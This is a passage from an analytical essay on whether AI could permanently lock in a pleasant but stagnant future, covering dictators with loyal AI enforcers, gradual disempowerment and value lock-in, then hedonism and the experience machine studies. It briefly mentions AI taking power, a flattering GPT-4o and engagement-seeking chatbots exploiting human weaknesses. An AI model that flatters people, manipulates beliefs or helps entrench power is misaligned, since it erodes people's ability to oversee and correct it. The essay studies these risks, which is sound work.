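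Rulers could also choose the values of later generations. Most new minds would probably be artificial, and their makers could decide what those minds wanted. The citizens of a dictatorship might then support it sincerely, so the dictator would not need to watch them. Huxley's world state tries to do this with conditioning, but still has to exile the people it fails to condition.

Designing new minds could make values permanent even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who chose their children's moral views, even if they meant well, could end it.

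People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose to become permanently certain of the faith, and a party member could choose never to stop supporting the party. Some of these changes would remove the desire to reverse them. Someone who chooses to obey a teacher, and to go on wanting to obey him, is unlikely ever to undo that choice.

Settling space could fix the distribution of power even if no single group ruled. Military theorists call a situation *defence-dominant* when holding territory is much easier than taking it. If star systems are defence-dominant, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light would use only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours. Groups could therefore claim star systems soon after AI had greatly expanded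 industry. Their claims would preserve whatever variety existed at the time, though, so discovery might continue in some star systems even if it stopped in others.

A ruler wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. A ruler who was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone knew how to make a regime permanent.

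### How an end to discovery could cause lock-in

Ending discovery can help make a regime permanent, as well as result from its permanence. If learning might change an AI system's values, a government can protect those values by limiting what there is to learn. Finnveden and colleagues describe increasingly drastic ways to do this. The government could keep its AI systems away from arguments that had caused trouble before, and stop research in philosophy. In the extreme case, it could halt technological progress and all other social change, so that no situation arose that the founders hadn't considered.

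They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. But a civilisation that stopped developing technology too early would eventually die out. The ageing sun will end complex life on Earth in perhaps one or two billion years, and leaving would require better technology than exists today.

New inventions have repeatedly upset existing powers, but this would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented every major technology. Such upheavals would become rarer even before then, as fewer inventions remained to be made. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. A mature civilisation would also have the means to leave Earth.

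Such a state is more likely to be permanent if technological discovery has already ended, because no new technology would arrive to upset it. But if people lost interest in research while machines continued it, new technology could still upset the order. And if a government banned research before technology matured, it would have to enforce the ban for as long as anything dangerous remained to be found.

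### How likely permanence is

Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could make many different sets of values last, but say little about whether anyone would. They accept that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders can't change, and that most people might come to agree about what is good if they thought about it long enough. Values might also settle without a plan or great effort in a world with mature technology, no ageing and cheap, reliable alignment.

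They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

One argument that lock-in is likely is that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will eventually enter one. A yearly chance of one in a thousand amounts to 63 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent over ten thousand. But the yearly chance could change, and the stable state could just as well be a free and inventive society with a durable constitution.

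MacAskill said in August 2025 that he expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. If the future will be either superb or worthless, and each is equally likely now, a fall of a third would mean that a well-informed observer in 2100 could typically predict the outcome with about 79 per cent confidence, up from 50. That would be a large change for one century, but it would leave much undecided. The estimate also covers every kind of lasting influence, including good ones, so the chance of a permanent sterile future must be much lower.

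In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary from the same month, MacAskill gives a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement, starts within ten years. Both estimates are his personal judgments from before the advances of 2026.

### Permanence without a plan

The mechanisms described so far mostly apply to the deliberate route, in which somebody sets out to keep power. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a way for drift to become permanent, which they called *gradual disempowerment*. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. People could lose influence over each of these systems without any AI seizing power or anyone intending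 it.

In their account of culture, songs, customs and beliefs used to spread only through people, so those that badly harmed the people who adopted them tended to die out. If AI systems write most of the stories, decide who sees them and keep many people company, a cultural trend can spread because it exploits a human weakness or because it benefits the AI systems. Meta's AI characters, which the company trained to be engaging, are an early example of this selection. Chatbots that lock in a population's beliefs would be part of the same process.

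The loss could become irreversible because people would have less and less to bargain with. Workers can't win a strike if machines do their jobs, and a government that gets its revenue from automated companies has less need to please voters. The companies could then use their wealth to shape the law and public debate.

Gradual disempowerment explains how people could lose the power to change course better than it explains how discovery could end. Automated companies competing for attention might produce new entertainment and technology faster than ever, even after people had permanently lost control.

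Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also contain feedback that slows a trend, because people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. They may do so early, in response to what they expect AI to become. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a *social singularity* and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

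People have already shown some resistance. Complaints helped end the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and thousands of mathematicians have signed the letter of protest about AI companies' use of open problems. However, resistance works only if people dislike what is happening and have some leverage over those responsible. A pleasant drift would give them less to dislike, and automation would reduce their leverage. Jedlička's objection is therefore persuasive about the coming years, but less so about a world where machines already do most of the work.

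### What could still break it

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep anyone's values stable. He points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that companies, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software can also last forever but "consistently rots".

Part of the answer is that none of these institutions could consult an unchanged copy of its founders. But such a copy would know less and less about the world around it. A judge preserved in 1900 would need a long education before ruling on a dispute about internet privacy, and that education might change the judge's values. Frequent resets don't solve this, because each new copy needs the same education. The problem is smallest in a world that hardly changes, which gives a government that fears drift another reason to prevent discovery.

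Competition is a more serious obstacle. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that some of the largest changes in history, such as the rise of agriculture, happened because of competitive pressure and not because anyone chose them. A society that gave up innovation would be vulnerable to neighbours that hadn't. If it and a rival started with economies of the same size, and its economy grew by 3 per cent a year while the rival's grew by 4 per cent, the rival's would be 2.6 times as large after a century and about 125 times as large after five.

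Assadi struggles to see what could stop such pressure other than a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders. AI might help bring about any of these, but none is certain. Two countries could, for example, build their armies from AI systems loyal to a treaty, if each could inspect the other's. Hanson doubts that a single AI system could improve quickly enough to take over the world, and expects that even a power that did dominate Earth would face alien competitors in about a billion years. But a billion years of stagnation would be permanent enough for almost any purpose.

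The physicist David Deutsch thinks stagnation itself would bring such an order down. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he calls an open society "the only stable kind" and argues that people solve new problems by guessing freely and criticising their guesses. Nobody can foresee every problem, and the more narrowly a society directs its members' creativity, the worse it copes with unexpected ones.

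But in the same essay he describes hundreds of thousands of years in which human cultures hardly changed. They raised children to dread new behaviour so thoroughly that in a typical generation nobody invented anything. Static societies can therefore last far longer than any open society has so far.

The two claims are compatible if individual groups often died of problems they couldn't solve while equally static neighbours survived and took their place. If a static world government failed in this way, it would have no neighbours to replace it. But an advanced AI civilisation could predict and manage most threats like the droughts and diseases that threatened the survival of prehistoric bands. It would be vulnerable mainly to problems nobody had imagined.

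Deutsch also denies that a government could have enforcers who were both inventive and permanently obedient, because he thinks real general intelligence has to be free to choose and revise its own goals. If he is right, obedient AI systems would fail at new problems, and inventive ones might rebel.

The mathematical results of 2026 count against Deutsch's view, because AI systems found new methods for problems that people had chosen. But a mathematical problem has a precise goal and fixed rules, which governing a society lacks, so a weaker version of his view could still be true.

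### Whether contentment makes an order more stable

People have less reason to rebel against a society devoted to pleasure than against one that demands sacrifice. This difference would disappear if a government could design its citizens, because it could make them equally loyal to a religion, an army or a field of study.

The advantage also depends on whether the order provides pleasure or a substitute for it, such as engagement. In the longer trials of AI companions, people's liking for warm chatbots faded within weeks. A society that drifted into maximizing engagement could end up with many bored and lonely people, who might welcome a change.

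A shortage of resources is unlikely to stop people who want only comfort from making their way of life permanent. Finnveden and colleagues expect a world with AGI to be extremely rich, so its inhabitants could easily afford strong protection against change. Rivals would be a greater danger if these people spent on pleasure what others spent on weapons. A patient maximiser would secure its position before spending on pleasure.

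Pleasure is a difficult aim to preserve because nobody knows which physical processes feel good, or whether a digital mind would feel anything. A rule that requires an election every four years is much easier to check. Suppose a government had filled its cities with happy digital citizens, and a scientist then showed that they felt nothing. The government would have to replace them all to keep to its purpose. Rulers who wanted to avoid that upheaval would have a reason to ban research on consciousness, and few other regimes would have the same reason.

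Whether a social order aims at pleasure makes little difference to how long it would last. Loyal enforcers, a lack of rivals and control over the values of new generations matter much more, and they would protect almost any aim.

### Keeping options open

The simplest safeguard is to put an expiry date on important decisions. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson suggested 19 years for every law and constitution. Since AI could bring a century of change in a few years, a law might instead expire after a certain amount of computing. MacAskill also suggests delaying the settlement of space, perhaps by making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

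Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a successful precedent. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, which took effect four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date achieves little if renewal is automatic. A law with a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals, but raising the chance of each renewal to 99.9 per cent gives it a 99 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

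Temporary measures could also lead to something better. MacAskill uses the word *viatopia* for a halfway state from which society is on course for a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future is. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares it to a good education, which is useful to a teenager who hasn't chosen a career. A viatopia might be rich, peaceful and open to argument, and would keep many different futures possible. Unlike a utopia, it has no final design, but it still gives people a way to decide which urgent problems to tackle first, which piecemeal reform does not.

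MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests reaching viatopia in small steps. The leading country might pause development of its most advanced AI for a month and use that time to decide whether to extend the pause. Or a global convention might spend a month writing a constitution that would last only a year. A commenter on the essay objected that this also describes a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. The steps resemble those of a ruler who turns ten secure years into twenty. The main difference is that the participants are supposed to change their minds along the way, but nothing guarantees that they will.

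Keeping options open also requires somebody to stop others from closing them. MacAskill's list for a viatopia includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. He has called this the "lock-in paradox", because people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson thinks this is more dangerous than MacAskill realises, because a central power strong enough to restrain competition while humanity reflects could also impose its own values, with fewer rivals to stop it.

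Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting also has drawbacks, because some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of gaining control of most of the resources in space. Both might agree now to share them equally, but once one country has won, it has little reason to share. A right to withdraw after 20 years would defeat the purpose of that agreement.

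Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. That would protect the future from a coup or a rogue AI, but not from a generation that designed its successors to agree with it. Those successors could vote freely every 20 years and renew everything each time. Limiting people's power to choose the values of new minds may therefore do more to keep the future open than any expiry date on the institution.

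## Whether pleasure is all that makes a future good

A pleasant world without discovery could last for ever and still not be a catastrophe, so the fourth premise is that it would be far worse than what humanity could have had. If hedonism is true, and pleasure is all that makes a future good, preventing a permanent world of happiness machines might be an enormous mistake.

Few philosophers are hedonists. Of the 967 who answered a question about well-being in 2020, 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards hedonism or something close to it, 19 per cent thought well-being consists in getting what one wants, and 53 per cent favoured an objective list of goods, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. But the case for hedonism is stronger than one would expect from its low support.

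### The case for hedonism

The case that only pleasure makes a future good begins with how people know that pleasure is good. Someone with a toothache can feel that it is bad without needing a theory. According to *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, people observe the goodness of pleasure and the badness of pain directly in their own experience, so ethics can start from observation. Knowledge seems different. A mathematician who finishes a proof feels satisfaction, but the idea that the proof is worth having for its own sake is a further belief.

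At most, this shows that pleasure is good. It leaves open whether other things are good too, so hedonists need a second argument. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick supplied one in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought that when people ask themselves calmly why knowledge, beauty or freedom matters, they can justify it only by what it contributes to the happiness of beings that feel. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended his position in a 2014 book. Singer had long held that a person's life goes well when her preferences are satisfied, and reading Sidgwick helped to change his mind, according to Oxford University Press' *Is pleasure all that matters?*

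Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, tests Sidgwick's claim by imagining a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that such a life is any good for her. Many people would agree, yet they could still reject hedonism, because knowledge might add value only when somebody enjoys it. Crisp asks why understanding, if it can add something alongside enjoyment, can't do so alone. But many ingredients work only in combination. Salt, for example, improves a soup but isn't good by itself. His test therefore counts against the belief that joyless knowledge is good for people, but not against the belief that enjoyed knowledge is worth more than the enjoyment alone.

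### From hedonism to happiness machines

Hedonists today have strong reasons to value knowledge as a means to pleasure. Research produced anaesthetics, and nobody knows which research will produce the next comparable advance. Another reason is psychological. Sidgwick observed that people who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it. A tennis player who tries to win usually enjoys the game more than one who keeps checking whether she is enjoying it. Rawlette (2010) argues that hedonists may therefore be justified in treating things other than pleasure as ends in themselves. A hedonist in charge of science funding might support much the same research as anyone else.

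In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) attribute this agreement to present circumstances. Money, education and health help people on almost any theory of well-being. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that the agreement will probably break down as people run out of these all-purpose improvements and gain the power to pursue one exact kind of well-being. Both of the hedonist's reasons for valuing knowledge would then weaken. Once engineers understood bliss well enough, further research would add little to it. The tennis player has to care about winning to enjoy the match only because human minds work that way, so a designed mind could have the enjoyment without the match.

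A rich human life takes food, housing, company and decades of learning, while bliss might need none of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if value adds up in proportion to the resources used, some arrangement must produce it most efficiently, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. For a hedonist, that arrangement might be a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If the resources behind one human life could instead run 1,000 simple minds, each as happy as that person, choosing the human life would give up 99.9 per cent of the available pleasure.

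Crisp illustrates the same trade-off with a story. A soul waiting to be born may choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at 77, or the life of an oyster, which has only mild pleasure but lasts as long as the soul likes. If Haydn enjoyed 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster a hundredth of a unit, the oyster's total would overtake his after 770,000 years. Crisp first answers that some enjoyments may be so much better than others that no quantity of the lesser kind makes up for losing them. For example, a reader might enjoy *Pride and Prejudice* more than any amount of cold lemonade. But he then has the angel in charge alter the soul's desires so that it would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. He accepts that the hedonist has to say the oyster's life is better in that case. Happiness machines are like the oyster in this second version of the story,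 produced in large numbers.

Hedonism commits someone to building happy machines only if they also assume that adding happy beings makes the world better, that no other value outweighs that happiness, and that the machines would really be conscious. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for an individual, and Crisp notes that a hedonist may also believe in values of other kinds, such as beauty. A hedonist who thinks morality is about helping those who already exist has no reason to build such machines.

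Engineered pleasure does not have to be uniform either. The philosopher David Pearce proposed in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology should abolish suffering and raise everyday happiness far above today's peaks. He wants gradients of bliss rather than a constant maximum, so that people can still tell better from worse and have a reason to act. A chemist in such a world might feel wonderful after a failed experiment and even better after a successful one, so she would keep experimenting.

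Some of the distaste for happiness machines may also come from imagining them from the outside. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* rejects one philosophical defence of hedonism, but it also warns against picturing perfected pleasure as "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip". The experience would seem nothing like that to whoever was having it.

### The experience machine as an argument

In 1974 Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A person inside would float in a tank with electrodes on her brain, and would seem to herself to be writing a great novel or making a friend. His 1989 version closes some loopholes. Trustworthy aliens supply the machines, everyone else has the same offer, the choice is for life, and people who enter forget that they did so. Nozick expected most readers to refuse. The argument against hedonism then runs as follows:

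1. If hedonism is true, a more pleasant life in the machine is better for a person than a less pleasant life outside it.
2. Most people would refuse the machine, even when they consider only their own good.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that something besides how life feels is good for people.
4. So hedonism is probably false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers this version to a simpler one that infers what is valuable from what most people value. Most people value wealth, for example, but a monk who doesn't is not obviously mistaken. The more careful version is still open to challenge, because anyone with a better explanation of the refusals can reject the third premise.

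People may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they worry that it will break down or feel that they can't abandon their children, although Nozick asked them to ignore such things. They may also have *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

### What the studies found

Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias in 2010 by reversing the experience machine thought experiment. He told students they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave, with 24 students for each version. When their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality in a reversed test, but that figure comes from the prison version. The Monaco result is better evidence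 for bias, but leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone the students knew, which is a reason to stay that has little to do with status quo bias.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the distortions one at a time. He gave seven versions of the story to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 16 per cent chose the machine. In the final version, 77 students advised a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his happiest moments in the machine. This time 55 per cent chose it. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the gap, which he puts at 40 percentage points, like this:

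| Change to the story | Rise in support for the machine |
|---|---|
| Fewer distractions, such as worries that it might fail | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Making the stranger's past half machine and half reality | 12 points |

Only the last change directly targets status quo bias, so by this count the bias explains 12 of the 40 points. Choosing for a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to the life they have now, and counting all of that effect as status quo bias brings the total to 24. An earlier run in 2011 gave a similar figure for the last change. In that run, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had lived both ways, compared with 48 per cent of 93 when he had not. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

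The results weaken the argument but do not show that hedonism is true. Even with the distortions reduced, 45 per cent of the students thought Boris should choose a real life that was much less enjoyable. Weijers concludes that his final version gives no strong evidence either way.

His 2018 surveys suggest that attachment to other people accounts for much of the reluctance to enter a machine. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42 per cent thought they should accept a place in one. He then gave 101 others a version in which their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and could not be reached, and acceptance rose to 68 per cent. A hedonist may say this shows that reality has little appeal without company, while an opponent may reply that real relationships were one of the things Nozick thought people valued. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that people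 may also refuse because they are averse to risk.

Whether people would accept artificial pleasure also depends on how it is delivered. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 29 per cent of people would accept an experience machine, but 53 per cent would accept an experience pill. The pill makes people feel much better without changing their view of the world, so they keep their real friends and jobs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill raises a different question, about whether feelings ought to suit the circumstances. That may be the more useful question here, because Huxley's citizens take soma among real people, and a comfortable society would probably look more like theirs than like people living in experience machines.

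Philosophers refuse the machine more often than the public in these studies. In the 2020 survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter and 13 per cent said they would. But it is doubtful that their training makes their answers more reliable. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr found philosophers only slightly more consistent than other people across versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had imagined the case wrongly or ignored its rules. One philosopher said they could not ignore "my husband and son".

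### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, offers the main reply to Weijers. The machine in Boris's story is far more enjoyable than real life, so people may choose it for him while still thinking that reality matters, as long as they think pleasure matters more. Choosing the machine over a life of torture doesn't make someone a hedonist. De Brigard's figures fit this reading, because far more students chose to stay in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco.

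Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and gave the story to 81 people online. Seventy-three (90 per cent) said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or still believed the machine was safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland had anticipated this objection. Participants had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split roughly evenly between the boxes.

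*Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018) describes a subtler difficulty, the "freebie problem". If both lives are equally happy, a person gives up no happiness by choosing reality. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should still choose reality, because it is just as good if she is right and better if she is wrong. So 90 per cent of people could choose reality even if they hardly value it.

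Weijers offered so much extra pleasure that even people who value reality might give up reality for it, while Rowland offered too little to give near-hedonists a reason to do so. An experiment that raised the pleasure in steps and recorded where each person switched would show how much happiness people will give up for a real life. Until someone runs one, it is fair to conclude that most people give reality some weight, but a limited amount, and that status quo bias had made it look larger.

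Crisp now thinks the experience machine is a distraction. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he imagines a virtual world that many people share. They could make real friends there, plan a hard climb up a virtual Kilimanjaro, and understand mathematics that is true in any world. The fear of living in a simulation is therefore separate from the fear of living without discovery, since a simulated civilisation could be full of discovery and people who never left the physical world could live without any. An opponent of hedonism has to show that knowledge or friendship adds something to a life beyond the pleasure it brings, wherever that life takes place.

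### Whether evolution explains the other values away

Hedonists also offer an explanation for why people value achievement and knowledge even if neither is good in itself. Crisp suggests that hunter-gatherers who achieved more won food and esteem from their companions. Groups would then have learned to admire achievement whatever its real worth. He also asks whether physics at Einstein's level would seem so valuable if everyone were as clever as Einstein, since part of its appeal may come from being rare.

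An evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit every belief. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) note that evolution presumably gave people the ability to add 7 and 5, but that this ability would not have helped anyone survive if it produced wrong answers, whereas a false belief about what is valuable might have helped a great deal. They use this kind of argument against egoism, the view that people have reason to do only what is best for themselves, and call the argument persuasive but not decisive.

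But evolution explains the love of pleasure at least as well as the love of knowledge, since animals that enjoyed sugar and sex left more descendants. If such a history discredits the value of knowledge, it should discredit the value of pleasure too, leaving nothing on the list of goods. Crisp grants that pleasure has an evolutionary history, but thinks its value depends less on other people's opinions, because every human being has sought it, while admiration for individual achievement varies between cultures. Curiosity, however, hardly varies in this way, since small children everywhere show it.

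A hedonist's best answer is to return to the example of toothache. She may say that she believes pain is bad because she feels it, not because the belief was useful to her ancestors. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* questions whether convictions about pleasure have such a privileged source. The debunking argument favours hedonism if they do, but otherwise it threatens the value of pleasure as much as any other value.

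### People made to want only comfort

The preference view, on which a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, supports the case against happiness machines only as long as nobody can choose what people want. Most people want to know things and to do things, as well as to feel pleasure. But if somebody could make them want only pleasure, a happiness machine would give them everything they wanted, and on this view their lives would go well.

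Suppose Leila wants ten things, including to finish a novel and to understand quantum physics, and gets seven of them. Tom's makers designed him to want only warmth and quiet music, and he gets both. If well-being is the share of a person's wishes that come true, Tom is at 100 per cent and Leila at 70. If it is the number of wishes that come true, Leila leads by seven to two, but Tom's makers could give him a thousand more wishes as easy to satisfy as the first two. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be satisfied with "tragically mediocre" circumstances.

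Defenders of the preference view often count only what a person would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. This lets them discount a preference for comfort that someone holds only because she has never known anything else, but not Tom's preferences, which his makers could design to survive any amount of information. The view does give a reason not to turn Leila into someone like Tom, because the change would frustrate the wishes she has now, whereas Tom never had any other wishes to frustrate. On this view, a society that altered its living members would do something wrong, but one that designed its next generation to be like Tom might not, unless the older generation's hopes for its descendants also count.

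According to an objective list theory of well-being, Tom is missing out. He has comfort but no knowledge or achievement, and probably no friendship, and being content doesn't make up for lacking them. But many people find it hard to believe that Tom's life is going badly when he likes everything about it and would go on liking it however much he learned.

The value of a future with little besides pleasure depends on how different goods combine. Suppose there are five goods (pleasure, knowledge, friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty), and a happiness machine scores 1 for pleasure and 0.01 for each of the others. If the total is the average of the scores, it is 0.21. If the total is their product, it is one hundred-millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest multiplication as one model of why a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. If five independent factors each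 fall at random between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only 0.03.

Someone who adds up the goods on an objective list, with no limit on how much pleasure can count, might still favour happiness machines if their bliss took few enough resources to produce. Objective list theorists who want to condemn the machines need some rule that stops pleasure from making up for the lack of other goods.

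### The mistake in either direction

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a mistake in either direction could be a great loss, which writers on comfortable futures usually miss. If an objective-list view is correct, a future of happiness machines without autonomy or growth loses almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, people who filled the future with striving, understanding and friendship would waste resources that could have supported vastly more bliss. Neither population would necessarily notice anything wrong, and the striving people would probably be proud of themselves.

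To compare such outcomes, Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best future that could realistically happen a value of 1. They use gambles to define the values in between, so a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best future and extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

A future can score low on this scale and still be a good place to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, free and wonderfully happy, with wars over and nature restored. If value grows in proportion to resources, such a world still achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible, because it stays near home while billions of galaxies go unused. The scale's gambles are also demanding. If a hedonist gives the rich human world one-hundredth of the value of the pleasure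 world, she should prefer a 2 per cent chance of the pleasure world, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of the rich one. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that views of this kind can seem fanatical, but they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible view that is easy to satisfy.

One might therefore also fear that AI could lock in a future of strenuous achievement. The fourth premise is only as probable as the views about value that support it.

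### Choosing under uncertainty

Someone who is unsure which view is right can still try to choose. Suppose she gives hedonism a probability of 0.4 and an objective-list view 0.6. Each view gives its favoured world 100 points and the other world 1. She can also divide the available resources evenly between the two worlds.

| World | If hedonism is true | If the objective list is true | Expected score |
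|---|---|---|---|
| All happiness machines | 100 | 1 | 40.6 |
| All rich human lives | 1 | 100 | 60.4 |
| An even split | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The first expected score is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 1, and the others are worked out the same way. If she wants the highest expected score, she should choose the rich world unless she thinks hedonism is more likely than not. But the rich world has a 40 per cent chance of losing 99 per cent of the value, and only the split gets about half the value whichever view is right.

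These sums assume that a point on the hedonist's scale is worth as much as a point on the objective list's. Giving each view's best world 100 points is a convention and doesn't show that equal amounts are at stake. If hedonism is true, the most intense bliss possible might matter three times as much as the best human civilisation would if the objective list is true. The hedonist's scores would then be 300 and 3, and the expected scores would change to 120.6 for the pleasure world and 61.2 for the rich one. The pleasure world overtakes the rich one once a hedonist point is worth more than 1.5 objective-list points. There is no agreed way to measure that ratio.

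The case for a compromise rests partly on this gap. An even split secures about half of the value possible under each view, whatever the exchange rate, because this comparison never adds one view's points to the other's. Someone who wants to avoid a near-total loss also has reason to prefer the split. Someone who cares only about the expected score does not, because the split's score in the table is always exactly halfway between the other two.

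The split would do better if value had diminishing returns. If value grew with the square root of resources, for example, half the resources would produce about 71 per cent of the value, so the split would score about 71 and beat both alternatives. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible views work this way. They argue that even if the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, humanity's contribution is probably so small a part of the total that returns would hardly diminish.

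A second reason for compromise is that different people will hold these views, and they can trade. For example, the objective-list party might care most about Earth and the nearby stars, which hold a tenth of all resources but three-fifths of the value it sees, while the hedonists don't mind where their machines are. Dividing every region in half gives each party 50 per cent of what it wants. If the objective-list party instead takes all of the nearby region and a ninth of the rest, it gets 64 per cent and the hedonists get 80. Forethought thinks trade or compromise among people who partly agree is the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, though only under the right conditions. Thinking about agreement and compromise helped raise MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from under 1 per cent of its potential to between 5 and 10 per cent.

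Compromise gets harder as the number of views grows. With three equally demanding views and no trade, the future scores about 34 out of 100 on each, so it is not mostly great on any of them. One way around this would be a kind of life that is highly valuable on several views at once. Pearce's blissful chemist, who still has something to find out, is a candidate. With two views, a world of such people would beat the even split if it scored more than 50.5 on both. But if the very best uses of resources are many times better than the nearly best, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect, a life designed to satisfy both views would probably fall well short on each.

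## Whether discovery is good in itself and whether it can run out

A person who rejects hedonism still has to say what a pleasant world without discovery would be missing. The claim that discovery is good could mean that knowing is good, that finding out is good, that being the first to find out is good, or that it is good for the world to keep changing. A world without discovery might have some of these goods in full while lacking others entirely.

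Suppose a machine proves a theorem about tilings. Omar reads in a newspaper that the theorem is true, Ines studies the machine's proof until she understands it, and Tomas spends a month finding his own proof, though he could have looked up the machine's. If knowing is good, Ines has gained a lot and Omar a little. If finding out is good, Tomas has gained something that Ines lacks. If only being first is good, none of them has gained anything good. If this is the last new theorem that any human or machine will ever prove, the three need not be worse off, but the world has stopped changing in one respect.

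### Knowing and understanding

Perfectionism is the view that a person's life goes well when she develops and exercises capacities central to human nature, such as reason. Hurka (2024), one of its leading defenders, argued that knowledge and achievement are parallel goods. A person gains knowledge when she makes her mind fit the world by forming true beliefs on good evidence, and she achieves something when she makes the world fit her mind by competently pursuing a goal and reaching it.

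Some knowledge is worth far more than the rest. In *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, Hurka suggests a rough way to measure the value of knowledge. Each thing a person knows is worth one unit, plus one for every other thing it helps to explain. Someone who knows how many grains of sand lie on each of seven beaches has seven units. Someone who knows a general law, two narrower laws it explains, and two particular facts explained by each narrower law also knows seven things. But her knowledge is worth 17 units, because the general law is worth seven, each narrower law three and each fact one.

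Omar learns isolated facts from his newspaper, while Ines can see how they are connected. Pritchard (2016) describes a similar gap in *Seeing It for Oneself*. A woman who asks an expert why there are tides, and hears that the moon's gravity causes them, now knows the answer. But she may have no idea how gravity causes them, and Pritchard thinks she should keep asking.

On these accounts, it doesn't matter who found the explanation or when. If machines discovered everything and people spent their lives coming to understand it, the world might contain more of this good than it does now. It would lose the good only if people stopped learning, or if discovery ended while most of what is worth understanding was still unknown.

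### Finding out for oneself

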